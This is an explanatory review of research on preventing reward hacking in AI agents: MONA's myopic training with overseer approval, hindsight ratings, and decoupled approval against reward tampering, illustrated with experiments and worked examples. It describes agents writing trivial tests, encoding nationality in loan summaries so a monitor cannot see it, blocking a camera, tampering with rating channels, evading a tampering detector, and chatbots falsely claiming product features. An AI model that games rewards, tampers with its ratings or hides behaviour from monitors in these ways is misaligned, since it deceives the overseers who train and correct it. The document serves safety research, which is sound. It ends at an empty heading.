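Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, each built so that a multi-step hack was available and easy to spot. In each main comparison, both methods received the same rewards for the same actions, including the ratings of individual steps, and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted toward earlier actions. The ordinary agents therefore also show what happens when designers rate every step but still train on the total reward.

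The first environment resembles the worked example. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked on simple programming problems described in English. It first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored for validity and correctness. The scoring instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the real quality of the programs with a separate set of good tests that weren't used in training.

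Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They concede that this probably affected what the model tried and learned in subtle ways.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. The ordinary agents earned more training reward, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned whatever list it received, unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's built-in sorting function. Later in training, ordinary agents often wrote programs that returned the same value every time.

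Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The ordinary agents' tests had begun to narrow before the training curves clearly showed the hack. In one problem, the task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary agent's tests contained no text longer than one word, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences.

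The result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. Lindner told Filan that the model probably favoured fuller tests even though its instructions were about correctness, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents didn't write trivial ones. The team never ran a version in which only correctness counted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that MONA can make use of a slight preference in the overseer, but it doesn't show what would happen without one.

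### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the same Gemini model processed invented loan applications. It summarised each application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. Another copy of Gemini acted as a monitor and penalised any direct or indirect reference in the summary to the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that an applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it 100% of the time. They wanted an agent that ignored nationality, even though using it would earn more reward. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.4 points.

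The researchers trained five agents with each method. The MONA agents came close to the best score possible without using nationality, and the ordinary agents scored well above it. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both groups. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The ordinary agents' decisions therefore depended on nationality, although the monitor detected no mention of it.

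To test whether this hack needed two steps, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so most of the hack was in the summary. Later the agent did clearly better than the copy, so its summaries and decisions had come to depend on each other.

The experiment provides less evidence about the approval half of MONA. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent behaved much as before. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The rating of the summaries also did not encourage useful ones. Lindner suggested to Filan that the MONA agents could still do the task because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length,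 so the agent could repeat most of the facts. On a task where a good first step is hard to find, the agent would need much more guidance from the overseer's rating.

Lindner also suspected the training was too weak to expose every problem. A MONA agent still earns reward in the second step for guessing nationality from any accidental clue in the summary. He thought harder training might teach it to use such clues, at least when the hidden fact is as simple as a choice between two nationalities.

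### Camera Dropbox

The third environment is a small grid-based game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, or after 50 moves. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice.

The game is small enough that Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the agent's best choice in every position instead of training a neural network. They worked out a policy that plays the game as intended and used its value for each position as the overseer's approval. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that took enough later rewards into account learned to block the camera.

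They repeated the comparison with neural networks, averaging ten runs for each method, and got the same pattern. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the data they released, the ordinary agents ended up hacking in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agents in none.

To test whether MONA works only by keeping agents from finding the hack, the researchers used it to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. MONA evidently changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent explores.

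This is the clearest of the three results, but also the furthest from practice. The approval came from a policy that could already play the game properly, which a real overseer would seldom have.

A fourth environment couldn't show whether MONA prevents hacking, because ordinary training didn't produce a hack to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to competing, just as they did under MONA. The researchers blamed their training setup.

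### How long a step should be

Designers who use MONA have to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer rates it. If Hugh rated every click, his assistant could hardly do anything he didn't understand, but he would spend all day rating clicks. If he rated a whole week's work at once, the survey trick would fit inside a single step, and MONA would not prevent it.

Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. Lindner told Filan that the best step is the longest one in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research task that would take an agent a day, he suggested letting it work for an hour and then judging whether its approach was good. Finding the limit would involve thinking through how the agent could cause harm in a given time and testing how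 well the overseers judge work of that length. Better overseers could allow longer steps. Safe steps might be short for a very capable agent, but nobody knows how short they would need to be.

In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah discussed an agent that books restaurant tables online. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu when the agent should have clicked on the booking page. The overseer can then approve of going back, so Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He also recommended steps much larger than a single click, each made up of perhaps a hundred such actions.

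Another way to give the agent more freedom is to keep the steps small but credit each action with the rewards of the next M steps, using the overseer's approval in place of all later rewards. With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Discounting also gives future rewards less weight, but only gradually, so a large enough distant reward can still influence what the agent does now. With a horizon of M steps, rewards beyond the limit don't count directly.

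Rewards beyond the horizon M can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose M is two days. Monday's action is trained on the rewards from Monday and Tuesday, but the assistant's behaviour on Tuesday is also trained on Wednesday's reward. The best action on Monday therefore depends on what the assistant will do on Tuesday to earn Wednesday's reward. Farquhar and colleagues say these effects are hard to predict, though probably milder than those of optimising for the distant reward directly.

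In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made the agent better at the game and more likely to block the camera. The researchers also added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The agent then needed a longer horizon to play well, but even with large errors the researchers could still find one at which it performed strongly without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent trained with very unreliable approval. These results fit the design of MONA, in which short-sighted training is meant to prevent the hack and approval is meant to make the agent competent.

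Looking further ahead doesn't always improve an agent's performance. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead gains 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and loses 91. Designers therefore can't assume that each extra step will slightly improve performance and slightly increase risk.

### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that fits into one step, such as a chatbot's flattering reply. In the coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs removed the incentive for this, since such a program needs a separate line for every test.

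They argue that this still leaves designers with an easier problem. In a single step, the agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer or interfere with the reward, and it can do less damage. Over many steps, it can also bring about situations that no human has experienced, where people are least able to judge its actions. Lindner told Filan that, if developers train future systems on long tasks in the ordinary way, he is significantly more worried about hacks that take several steps. The argument is weaker for an agent that can do a great deal of harm in one step, so the approach depends heavily on keeping steps short.

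A MONA agent will also almost always earn less of the reward measured in training than an ordinary agent, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. This did no harm in the coding experiment, where the measured reward was misleading and the MONA agents wrote better programs. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, a MONA agent does perform worse, and it would miss moves like AlphaGo's Move 37.

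How much this matters depends on how much better an overseer is at judging actions than at choosing them himself. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results for an agent that optimises its objective perfectly. If the approval reflects the true value of each position under the best possible play, MONA finds the best policy. If it reflects how well a particular expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as that expert, and possibly better, whereas a perfect imitator would only match him. An expert who can tell which of two positions he would rather play from can therefore train an agent to play better than he does, though the proofs don't establish how much better.

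Filan, who follows computer Go, thought that some opening moves computers have discovered illustrate the drawback better than Move 37 does. Lee Sedol thought hard about Move 37 when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but soon began to see the sense in it. The point of the opening moves may become clear only ten moves later, though an overseer who could look that far ahead might still approve of them. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur, or of a program that plays at that level, and measuring how far the trained program surpassed its overseer.

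Lindner liked the proposal. He expected agents trained with MONA to miss some exceptionally good moves but still perform well beyond human level. He said he often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it excellent, although he would never have come up with it. An experiment like Filan's would measure, at least for one game, how much performance MONA loses and how far beyond human level its agents still get.

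The two also compared MONA with quantilization, in which an agent aims to do fairly well instead of as well as possible. The idea is that the very highest rewards are the most likely to come from hacks. Designers have to decide how well the agent should do, much as they have to choose a step size for MONA. Lindner didn't think either method was clearly better in theory and wanted somebody to test them against each other. He also said that collecting approval is expensive, and that cost probably outweighs any savings in computing time from MONA.

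### Whether to use it now

In a 2025 post, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because they considered the systems too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss of performance. Developers could still watch for reward hacking and correct the reward whenever they found it. Shah added in the comments that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time, let alone hacking over several steps.

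The researchers expected this to stop working as systems improved. In one of their examples, an agent learning to make money with a computer discovers that it can email ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A basic scanner catches the outgoing code. If developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to disguise the code instead of giving up the scheme. Under MONA, disguising the code would earn the agent no extra reward unless the overseer saw some benefit in it. The researchers therefore made an exception to their advice for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

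Developers already do something similar to MONA when they train chatbots on human feedback. Lindner told Filan that such training usually optimises one response at a time. The difference would appear with agents that work through long tasks, where there is still little evidence. Lindner said his team had wanted far more realistic tests, but the language models available at the start were too poor at long tasks for any reinforcement learning to work well. He expected such tests to be much easier by 2025.

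No larger test appears to have followed, and no developer appears to have reported using MONA in a product. Heath went back to Camera Dropbox with short training runs. Some research on agents has gone in the opposite direction. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final result can be enough to train language models, even small ones, for long interactive tasks. If that holds up, developers will have little reason other than safety to pay for step-by-step ratings.

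The safety reason has become stronger since Shah's comment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the typical hacks of agents that write code and use tools. MONA could help only with hacks that take more than one step to increase the reward, and only if the overseer doesn't rate the first steps too highly.

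## Deciding how the overseer rates an action

An agent trained on approval learns to take the actions its overseer rates highly, so the overseer needs a rule for rating them. Christiano's basic rule, in his essay on Arbital, is that Hugh, the overseer, should rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. In simple situations he can give the best action a 1 and every other action a 0.

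If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings perfectly, he would do what Hugh would have told him to do, and the gaps between the ratings wouldn't matter. Usually, though, Arthur is unsure what Hugh would say and has to average over several possible ratings. Christiano uses a scale from 0 to 1 to allow for this uncertainty, and the exact numbers affect Arthur's choice because he is averaging them.

### The bridge

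Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, driving gets the 1 when the bridge is sound, and waiting gets it when the bridge is about to fall. Arthur's expected ratings are:

Driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

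Arthur drives, although Hugh would hardly want him to run a 1% risk of disaster to save some time. Each of Hugh's ratings correctly identifies the better action but doesn't show how much worse the other one is.

Now suppose that Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, waiting 0.9 and a collapse −100. These numbers are only illustrative. Waiting is worth 0.9 whatever happens, and driving is worth much less:

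Driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Arthur waits. With these ratings he would drive only if he put the chance of a collapse below about 1 in 1,000.

Hugh could express the same preferences without negative ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, he could give a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and waiting about 0.999. But the scale has to be fine enough. If he rated actions out of five, and gave a safe crossing five, waiting four and a collapse one, driving would have an expected rating of 4.96, so Arthur would drive.

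The gaps between ratings should reflect what is at stake. Christiano suggests two ways to do this. Hugh can give risky behaviour a bad rating, so that driving across the bridge earns a high rating only if Arthur knows it is safe. The top rating then goes to the action that was best given what Arthur knew beforehand, even if a riskier one would have turned out well. Alternatively, Hugh can rate actions by the value of their outcomes, giving a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for being too cautious. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

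To penalise risky behaviour, Hugh has to know what Arthur believed. This is one reason Christiano wants Hugh to understand what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering. If Hugh instead rates actions by their outcomes, Arthur has to weigh the risk himself, and he will still drive if he wrongly estimates the chance of a collapse at 1 in 100,000. If Hugh can see how Arthur arrived at that estimate, he can give Arthur a lower rating for carelessness.

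Giving 1 only to the best action also discourages Arthur from checking. Suppose he could stop and inspect the bridge. If Hugh already knows its condition, he would never consider inspection the best action, because Arthur could save time by driving across a sound bridge or staying off a bad one. Inspection therefore gets a 0 either way, and so does asking Hugh. Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows.

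### How long the overseer should think

Christiano has Arthur predict the rating Hugh would give an action after "a few hours" of thought. More time would let Hugh notice more, but Christiano worries that very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities. Someone who thought for a thousand years, or who found himself inside a thought experiment, might care less about the real world or come to believe he was living in a simulation. Arthur would then handle Hugh's email according to concerns that Hugh might not recognise as his own.

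A few hours of thought is close enough to ordinary life that Christiano doesn't expect Hugh's values or beliefs to change much. It is also easier to predict and leaves less time for strange lines of thought. Christiano suggests specifying that Hugh spends those hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

When people provide the ratings for training, they can finish them after the agent acts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that overseers can put a great deal of effort into a rating, even running a prediction market or an entire research project, as long as they don't base it on the action's actual results. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, but a misleading explanation might win approval.

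### Six ways to produce a rating

MONA adds the overseer's approval to each action's immediate reward, but designers still have to choose where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six options, which differ mainly in how much the rating depends on what happens after the action. If training works perfectly, they expect more dependence on outcomes to bring higher measured reward and less safety, because the agent can then learn strategies that people don't understand. Roughly from safest to least safe, the options are:

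1. Hugh predicts how he would finish the task himself, and rates the action by whether it would help him. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive. An assistant would earn nothing for setting up a filing system that only it could use.
2. Hugh predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can now learn plans that Hugh couldn't have made or carried out, provided that he can see why each step helps. Its safety depends on his not being fooled about a step's usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.
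3. Hugh asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team. The agent can learn any plan the forecaster understands, but Hugh has to trust the forecaster to tell him about problems. If he asks only what score his assistant will get on Friday's satisfaction survey, a good forecaster may notice that the survey covers only easy messages and correctly predict a high score. Hugh would then reward the trick without knowing about it.
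4. Hugh finishes the task himself, either in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the reward he gets as the rating. He no longer has to guess how useful the action was. This doesn't reward tricks that he would almost never complete, but it does reward those he might complete by accident. With an easy survey, he would get a high score on Friday however he had handled the difficult messages.
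5. A copy of the agent finishes the task in a simulator. The agent can learn any strategy that works there, however obscure, so most of MONA's protection is gone. It still has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.
6. Hugh lets the task run to the end in the real environment and calculates the rating from the final reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The agent gets all the performance of ordinary training and no extra safety.

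Farquhar and colleagues leave it to later research to determine which option works best in a realistic setting. They rank the options mostly by reasoning about incentives, though they tested one of the less safe ones.

### When the rating came from the outcome

The test used the loan task, in which the agent summarises an application and then decides from the summary whether to accept it. In the main experiment, a monitor rated each summary by looking for references to nationality. In this test, the researchers instead had a frozen model, which training didn't change, make the decision from the summary. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. This is a version of the fourth option, with the frozen model in Hugh's place.

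Reward hacking returned, even though the researchers were still training the agent with MONA. Changing only the nationality on an application affected the decisions. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model was responding to that tone.

Summaries from the ordinary agents in the main experiment show how subtle this can be. In the invented data, the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low, but when she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful consideration. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so a monitor would have had little to object to.

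MONA normally prevents this by giving the agent no credit on the first step for a reward it earns on the second. But the frozen model's approval reintroduced that reward into the first step. The agent could then gain by steering the frozen model, though no longer by cooperating with its own future self. A model that reads a discouraging summary is already more likely to reject the application, so the agent didn't have to teach it a code.

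A human overseer could be just as easy to steer. A loan officer who would never knowingly discriminate might still reject more English applicants after reading gloomier summaries of their finances. If the agent received the same biased reward for her decisions, it would learn to write such summaries.

The researchers deliberately built a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that every outcome-based rating leads to hacking. If the reward had depended only on the applicant's cash flow, the agent would have gained by making the cash flow clear. But designers often can't tell whether their reward is flawed, and MONA is meant for those cases.

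### Ratings from a learned model

Overseers can't rate every action by hand in a large training run, so developers usually train a model to predict their ratings. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in Camera Dropbox, the grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice.

With ideal ratings, the MONA agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment had played as intended in 99.9% of cases, while the ordinary agents did so in 7.7% and mostly hacked. Heath replaced the ideal ratings with ratings calculated from two simple statistical models. Given a position and a move, one model estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other estimated the probability of hacking. The rating was the first probability minus the second.

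With the best of these learned raters, the agent never hacked, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither in the remaining 88%. Heath trained the rater on 512 examples and the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment.

The study therefore gives little evidence that the learned rater prevented the hack. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might make it either competent or dishonest. Most of the results also come from a single run in one small game. Heath presents the study as a pilot and suggests repeating it with a full training budget.

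Another difficulty with this kind of rater is that somebody has to recognise hacks in the examples used to train the model that predicts hacking. MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise them. A rater trained without labelled hacks would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Hindsight or foresight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters should see the consequences of an AI's advice before judging it. A rater who hasn't seen the consequences has to predict them, and the AI's own words can influence that prediction. Training then rewards the AI for making people too optimistic.

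One method simulates the consequences of an action. A chatbot gives advice, a simulated customer acts on it, and a language model generates the result. The evaluator sees this result before rating the chatbot. If the language model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't make the result look better by describing it attractively.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for showing raters more of the future. If they see the next N steps, the part they miss can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

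γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a single step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit falls from 18 when N is 0 to about 0.09 when N is 50. The calculation accounts only for how much of the future the raters see, not for errors in the simulation.

In the main test, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, but the customers had to ask about them. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it lacked a feature the customer required. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scored 0. Another language model stood in for the human raters during training.

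When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

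The researchers then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
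| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. This is a serious problem for any method that relies on quick impressions. However, the participants were ordinary shoppers who couldn't check the chatbots' claims, and they read replies the researchers had generated in advance for only ten scenarios.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang and colleagues address a single-step hack, in which the chatbot tells customers what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks, and cite the frozen model as an example of how hindsight can encourage them. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks, such as giving overseers more help in judging the agent's work.

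The two results are compatible because the agents had different kinds of influence. The chatbot could mislead customers about a television's resolution but couldn't change it, and the researchers scored each purchase against the true specifications. In the loan task, the agent's summary helped determine the decision, and the reward for that decision was wrong. Hindsight would therefore help Hugh rate his assistant's advice about which printer to buy. It would be much less useful for the satisfaction survey, because the score he saw on Friday would come from a survey that the assistant had written.

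Simulated hindsight also resembles the fourth of Farquhar and colleagues' options, since a person finishes the task and the result affects the rating. The customer still sees the conversation and has to act on it, even when it is hidden from the simulator. In a longer task, an agent might steer people towards outcomes that merely look good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated, multi-stage processes, and propose simulations that adapt to the situation.

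Hindsight also brings back the bridge problem, because a rater who has seen the outcome knows whether the bridge held. In the shopping test, some product descriptions didn't specify every feature. If the chatbot guesses that a television has 8K resolution and happens to be right, the customer will be pleased. To discourage guessing, raters have to penalise wrong guesses heavily enough to outweigh the reward for lucky ones, or check what the chatbot knew when it gave the advice.

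## Keeping the agent's actions from corrupting its ratings

Whatever rule Hugh uses to rate actions, his ratings have to reach the training algorithm unchanged. Suppose he scores his email assistant's work on a form, and the assistant has access to the form's settings. It could make the form add 5 points to every score. Hugh would rate that action 0, but the altered form would record his 0 as a 5. Training would then make the assistant more likely to do it again.

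Training each action only on its own rating, as MONA does, doesn't prevent this, because an action can inflate its own rating. Longer steps make the problem worse. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to choose among large actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, and one of these could set off a whole sequence of tampering.

Hugh could rate each action before the assistant takes it. If the assistant proposed altering the form, his score of 0 would then be recorded, because the form would still be working when he entered it. But the assistant would have to wait for him at every step. Decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection without the wait.

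### One action to take, another to ask about

In each situation, an agent's policy gives every available action a probability. An ordinary algorithm draws one action, has the agent take it, and trains on its rating. Decoupled approval uses two draws:

1. The agent observes the situation, s.
2. It draws an action to take, a, and separately draws an action to ask about, k. Both draws use the same policy, and neither affects the other.
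3. The agent takes a, which may change the rating process.
4. The overseer rates k as a choice in the original situation. The agent receives this rating, d, including any change that a has made to it.
5. The algorithm adjusts the policy's internal settings, θ, using only the rating of k:

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in situation s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change the settings to make k more likely. The small number α controls the size of the change. A high rating makes k more likely, whatever the agent did. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions with high ratings.

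For illustration, suppose the assistant can either work or tamper, and does each half the time. Hugh would rate working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating the form is recording. In ordinary training, working gets 1 and tampering gets 5, so the assistant learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, four cases are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action Hugh rates | Hugh's rating | Recorded rating |
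|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 6 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 5 |

The recorded ratings average 3.5 for working and 2.5 for tampering. Both averages are 2.5 too high, so working keeps its true lead of 1. If the assistant tampered nine times in ten, the averages would be 5.5 and 4.5, and the lead would still be 1.

A single step can still make tampering more likely. In the last row, the assistant tampers, happens to ask about tampering, and gets a 5. Over many steps this does no harm, because a question about working is just as likely to get the same bonus.

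### Why the bonus cancels

Uesato and colleagues prove this in general in Proposition 7 of their paper. They assume that tampering adds some amount, c, to the rating, and that c doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. If δ(s, k) is the overseer's true rating of k, the average adjustment is α times

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

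The first term on the right is what the agent would get from ratings that nobody could alter. The second term splits into two averages because c depends on the action taken, which the agent draws independently of k. The last of these averages is always zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so the changes that make each action more likely cancel out when the algorithm weights them by how often the agent asks about each action. The second term is therefore zero, however large the bonus is.

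Suppose one setting in the example controls how much the assistant favours working, with ∇ log π equal to ½ for working and −½ for tampering. Decoupled training then gives an average push of ½ × (1 + 6 − 0 − 5) / 4 = 0.25, the same as with an honest form. Ordinary training gives ½ × (1 − 5) / 2 = −1, which moves the assistant towards tampering.

The proof doesn't require Hugh to recognise tampering. Even if he didn't understand what changing the form's settings would do, and rated it only slightly below working, training would still favour working. He does have to rate the actions accurately apart from any tampering, and Uesato and colleagues leave it to others to work out how to get such ratings.

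### When independent draws aren't enough

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the two actions independently was not enough for this algorithm.

The agent's estimates change during training. When tampering has the higher estimate, the agent tampers more often and also asks about tampering more often, so its questions about tampering tend to come when ratings are inflated. Its questions about working tend to come when working has the higher estimate, so they tend to get honest ratings. Tampering therefore looks better than it is over the whole of training, even though the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently at every step.

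The remedy is to make larger adjustments for actions the agent seldom asks about. The researchers tested it on a problem with two actions whose true ratings were 1 and 0, where the worse action added 10 to the recorded rating. The agent preferred the better action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the remedy, in 15 without it, and in none with ordinary approval.

They then tested the policy gradient version on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and four actions. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the true reward that the source of its ratings could earn. Decoupled approval succeeded on all 1,000 problems and ordinary approval on 35%.

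### Apples and blocks

These small problems were built to satisfy the proof's assumption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a more demanding test. In most simulations, an agent receives its reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, a 3D world, the gap between two blocks represents the rating, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block changes only the next reading, while moving the other changes every later reading too.

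In the main task, called Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple worth 10. The large apple lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

A neural network already trained on the task with the true rewards provided the ratings in place of a human overseer. Each rating measured how much better an action was than the average of the available actions, with no deliberate penalty for tampering. The approval agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded value ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

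| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy gradient version of decoupled approval did no worse than this. The Q-learning version tampered somewhat more, and without its correction the figure rose to 19%.

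Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval and short-sighted training alone. Agents trained on ordinary approval collected apples as intended and didn't go out of their way to reach a block, but when their route took them past one, they picked it up or threw it. Decoupling removed much of this tampering, but with policy gradients it made little difference to the score. Each approval result averages only two training runs, whose scores could differ by nearly a point, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

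Penalising the agent when a trained detector caught it tampering did not solve the problem, because the agent learned to evade the detector. In a second task, where agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones, decoupling had no clear benefit. Ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes there, which the researchers attribute to a rater they had trained to avoid tampering. Decoupling matters most when the overseer can't recognise tampering.

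### Tampering that favours particular answers

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. If Hugh's assistant puts him in a good mood before he fills in the form, he may rate everything a point higher, and decoupling cancels the extra point. But if the assistant persuades him that deleting complaints is good practice, only his ratings of deleting complaints go up, and decoupling doesn't cancel that increase.

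Suppose tampering in the earlier example adds 5 only to ratings of tampering. Working still gets a 1 whatever the assistant does. Tampering gets a 0 if the assistant is working when it asks for the rating and a 5 if the assistant is tampering. The average for tampering is 2.5, which is higher than the 1 for working, so even decoupled training favours tampering.

Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing", and think their assumption is too strong for many real situations. They suspect that decoupled approval could still work if the agent rarely takes these actions. In the example, if the assistant tampers with probability p, the recorded rating of tampering averages 5p, which is less than 1 when p is below 0.2. An assistant that starts out tampering 10% of the time will tend to learn to work, while one that starts at 30% will tend to tamper more. Ordinary training favours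 tampering in both cases. The safe range shrinks as tampering becomes more effective. With a bonus of 100, the assistant would have to start out tampering less than 1% of the time.

A limited rating scale also breaks the assumption. If the highest possible rating were 5, the 6 in the table would become a 5, and working's average lead would fall from 1 to a half. An assistant that tampered every time would get a 5 for everything and learn nothing about what Hugh wanted.

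Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an earlier study of decoupled feedback, proves that learning can be impossible, even with decoupled feedback, if nothing limits how tampering changes the feedback. To avoid this, the paper assumes that some situations are safe and that only a limited number are corrupt.

REALab is a weak test of what happens when the assumption fails. Uesato and colleagues say that their environments don't strictly satisfy it, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks allow only simple kinds of tampering. An agent can shift all later ratings by a fixed amount or change the current one, but it can't permanently raise the ratings of particular actions. It can also collect apples without noticing the blocks. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to predict how its user will respond to do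 its job, and it can use the same knowledge to influence the user. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard failure in REALab as a strong warning, but don't treat success as proof that a method will work in the real world.

Decoupling also makes Hugh's job harder, because he often has to rate an action the assistant didn't take. He can't observe the outcome, so he has to imagine it. Rating such an action in hindsight would require simulating its outcome, which can bring back reward hacking, as it did in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar in spirit to MONA but think it relies on stronger assumptions.

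### Tampering by language models

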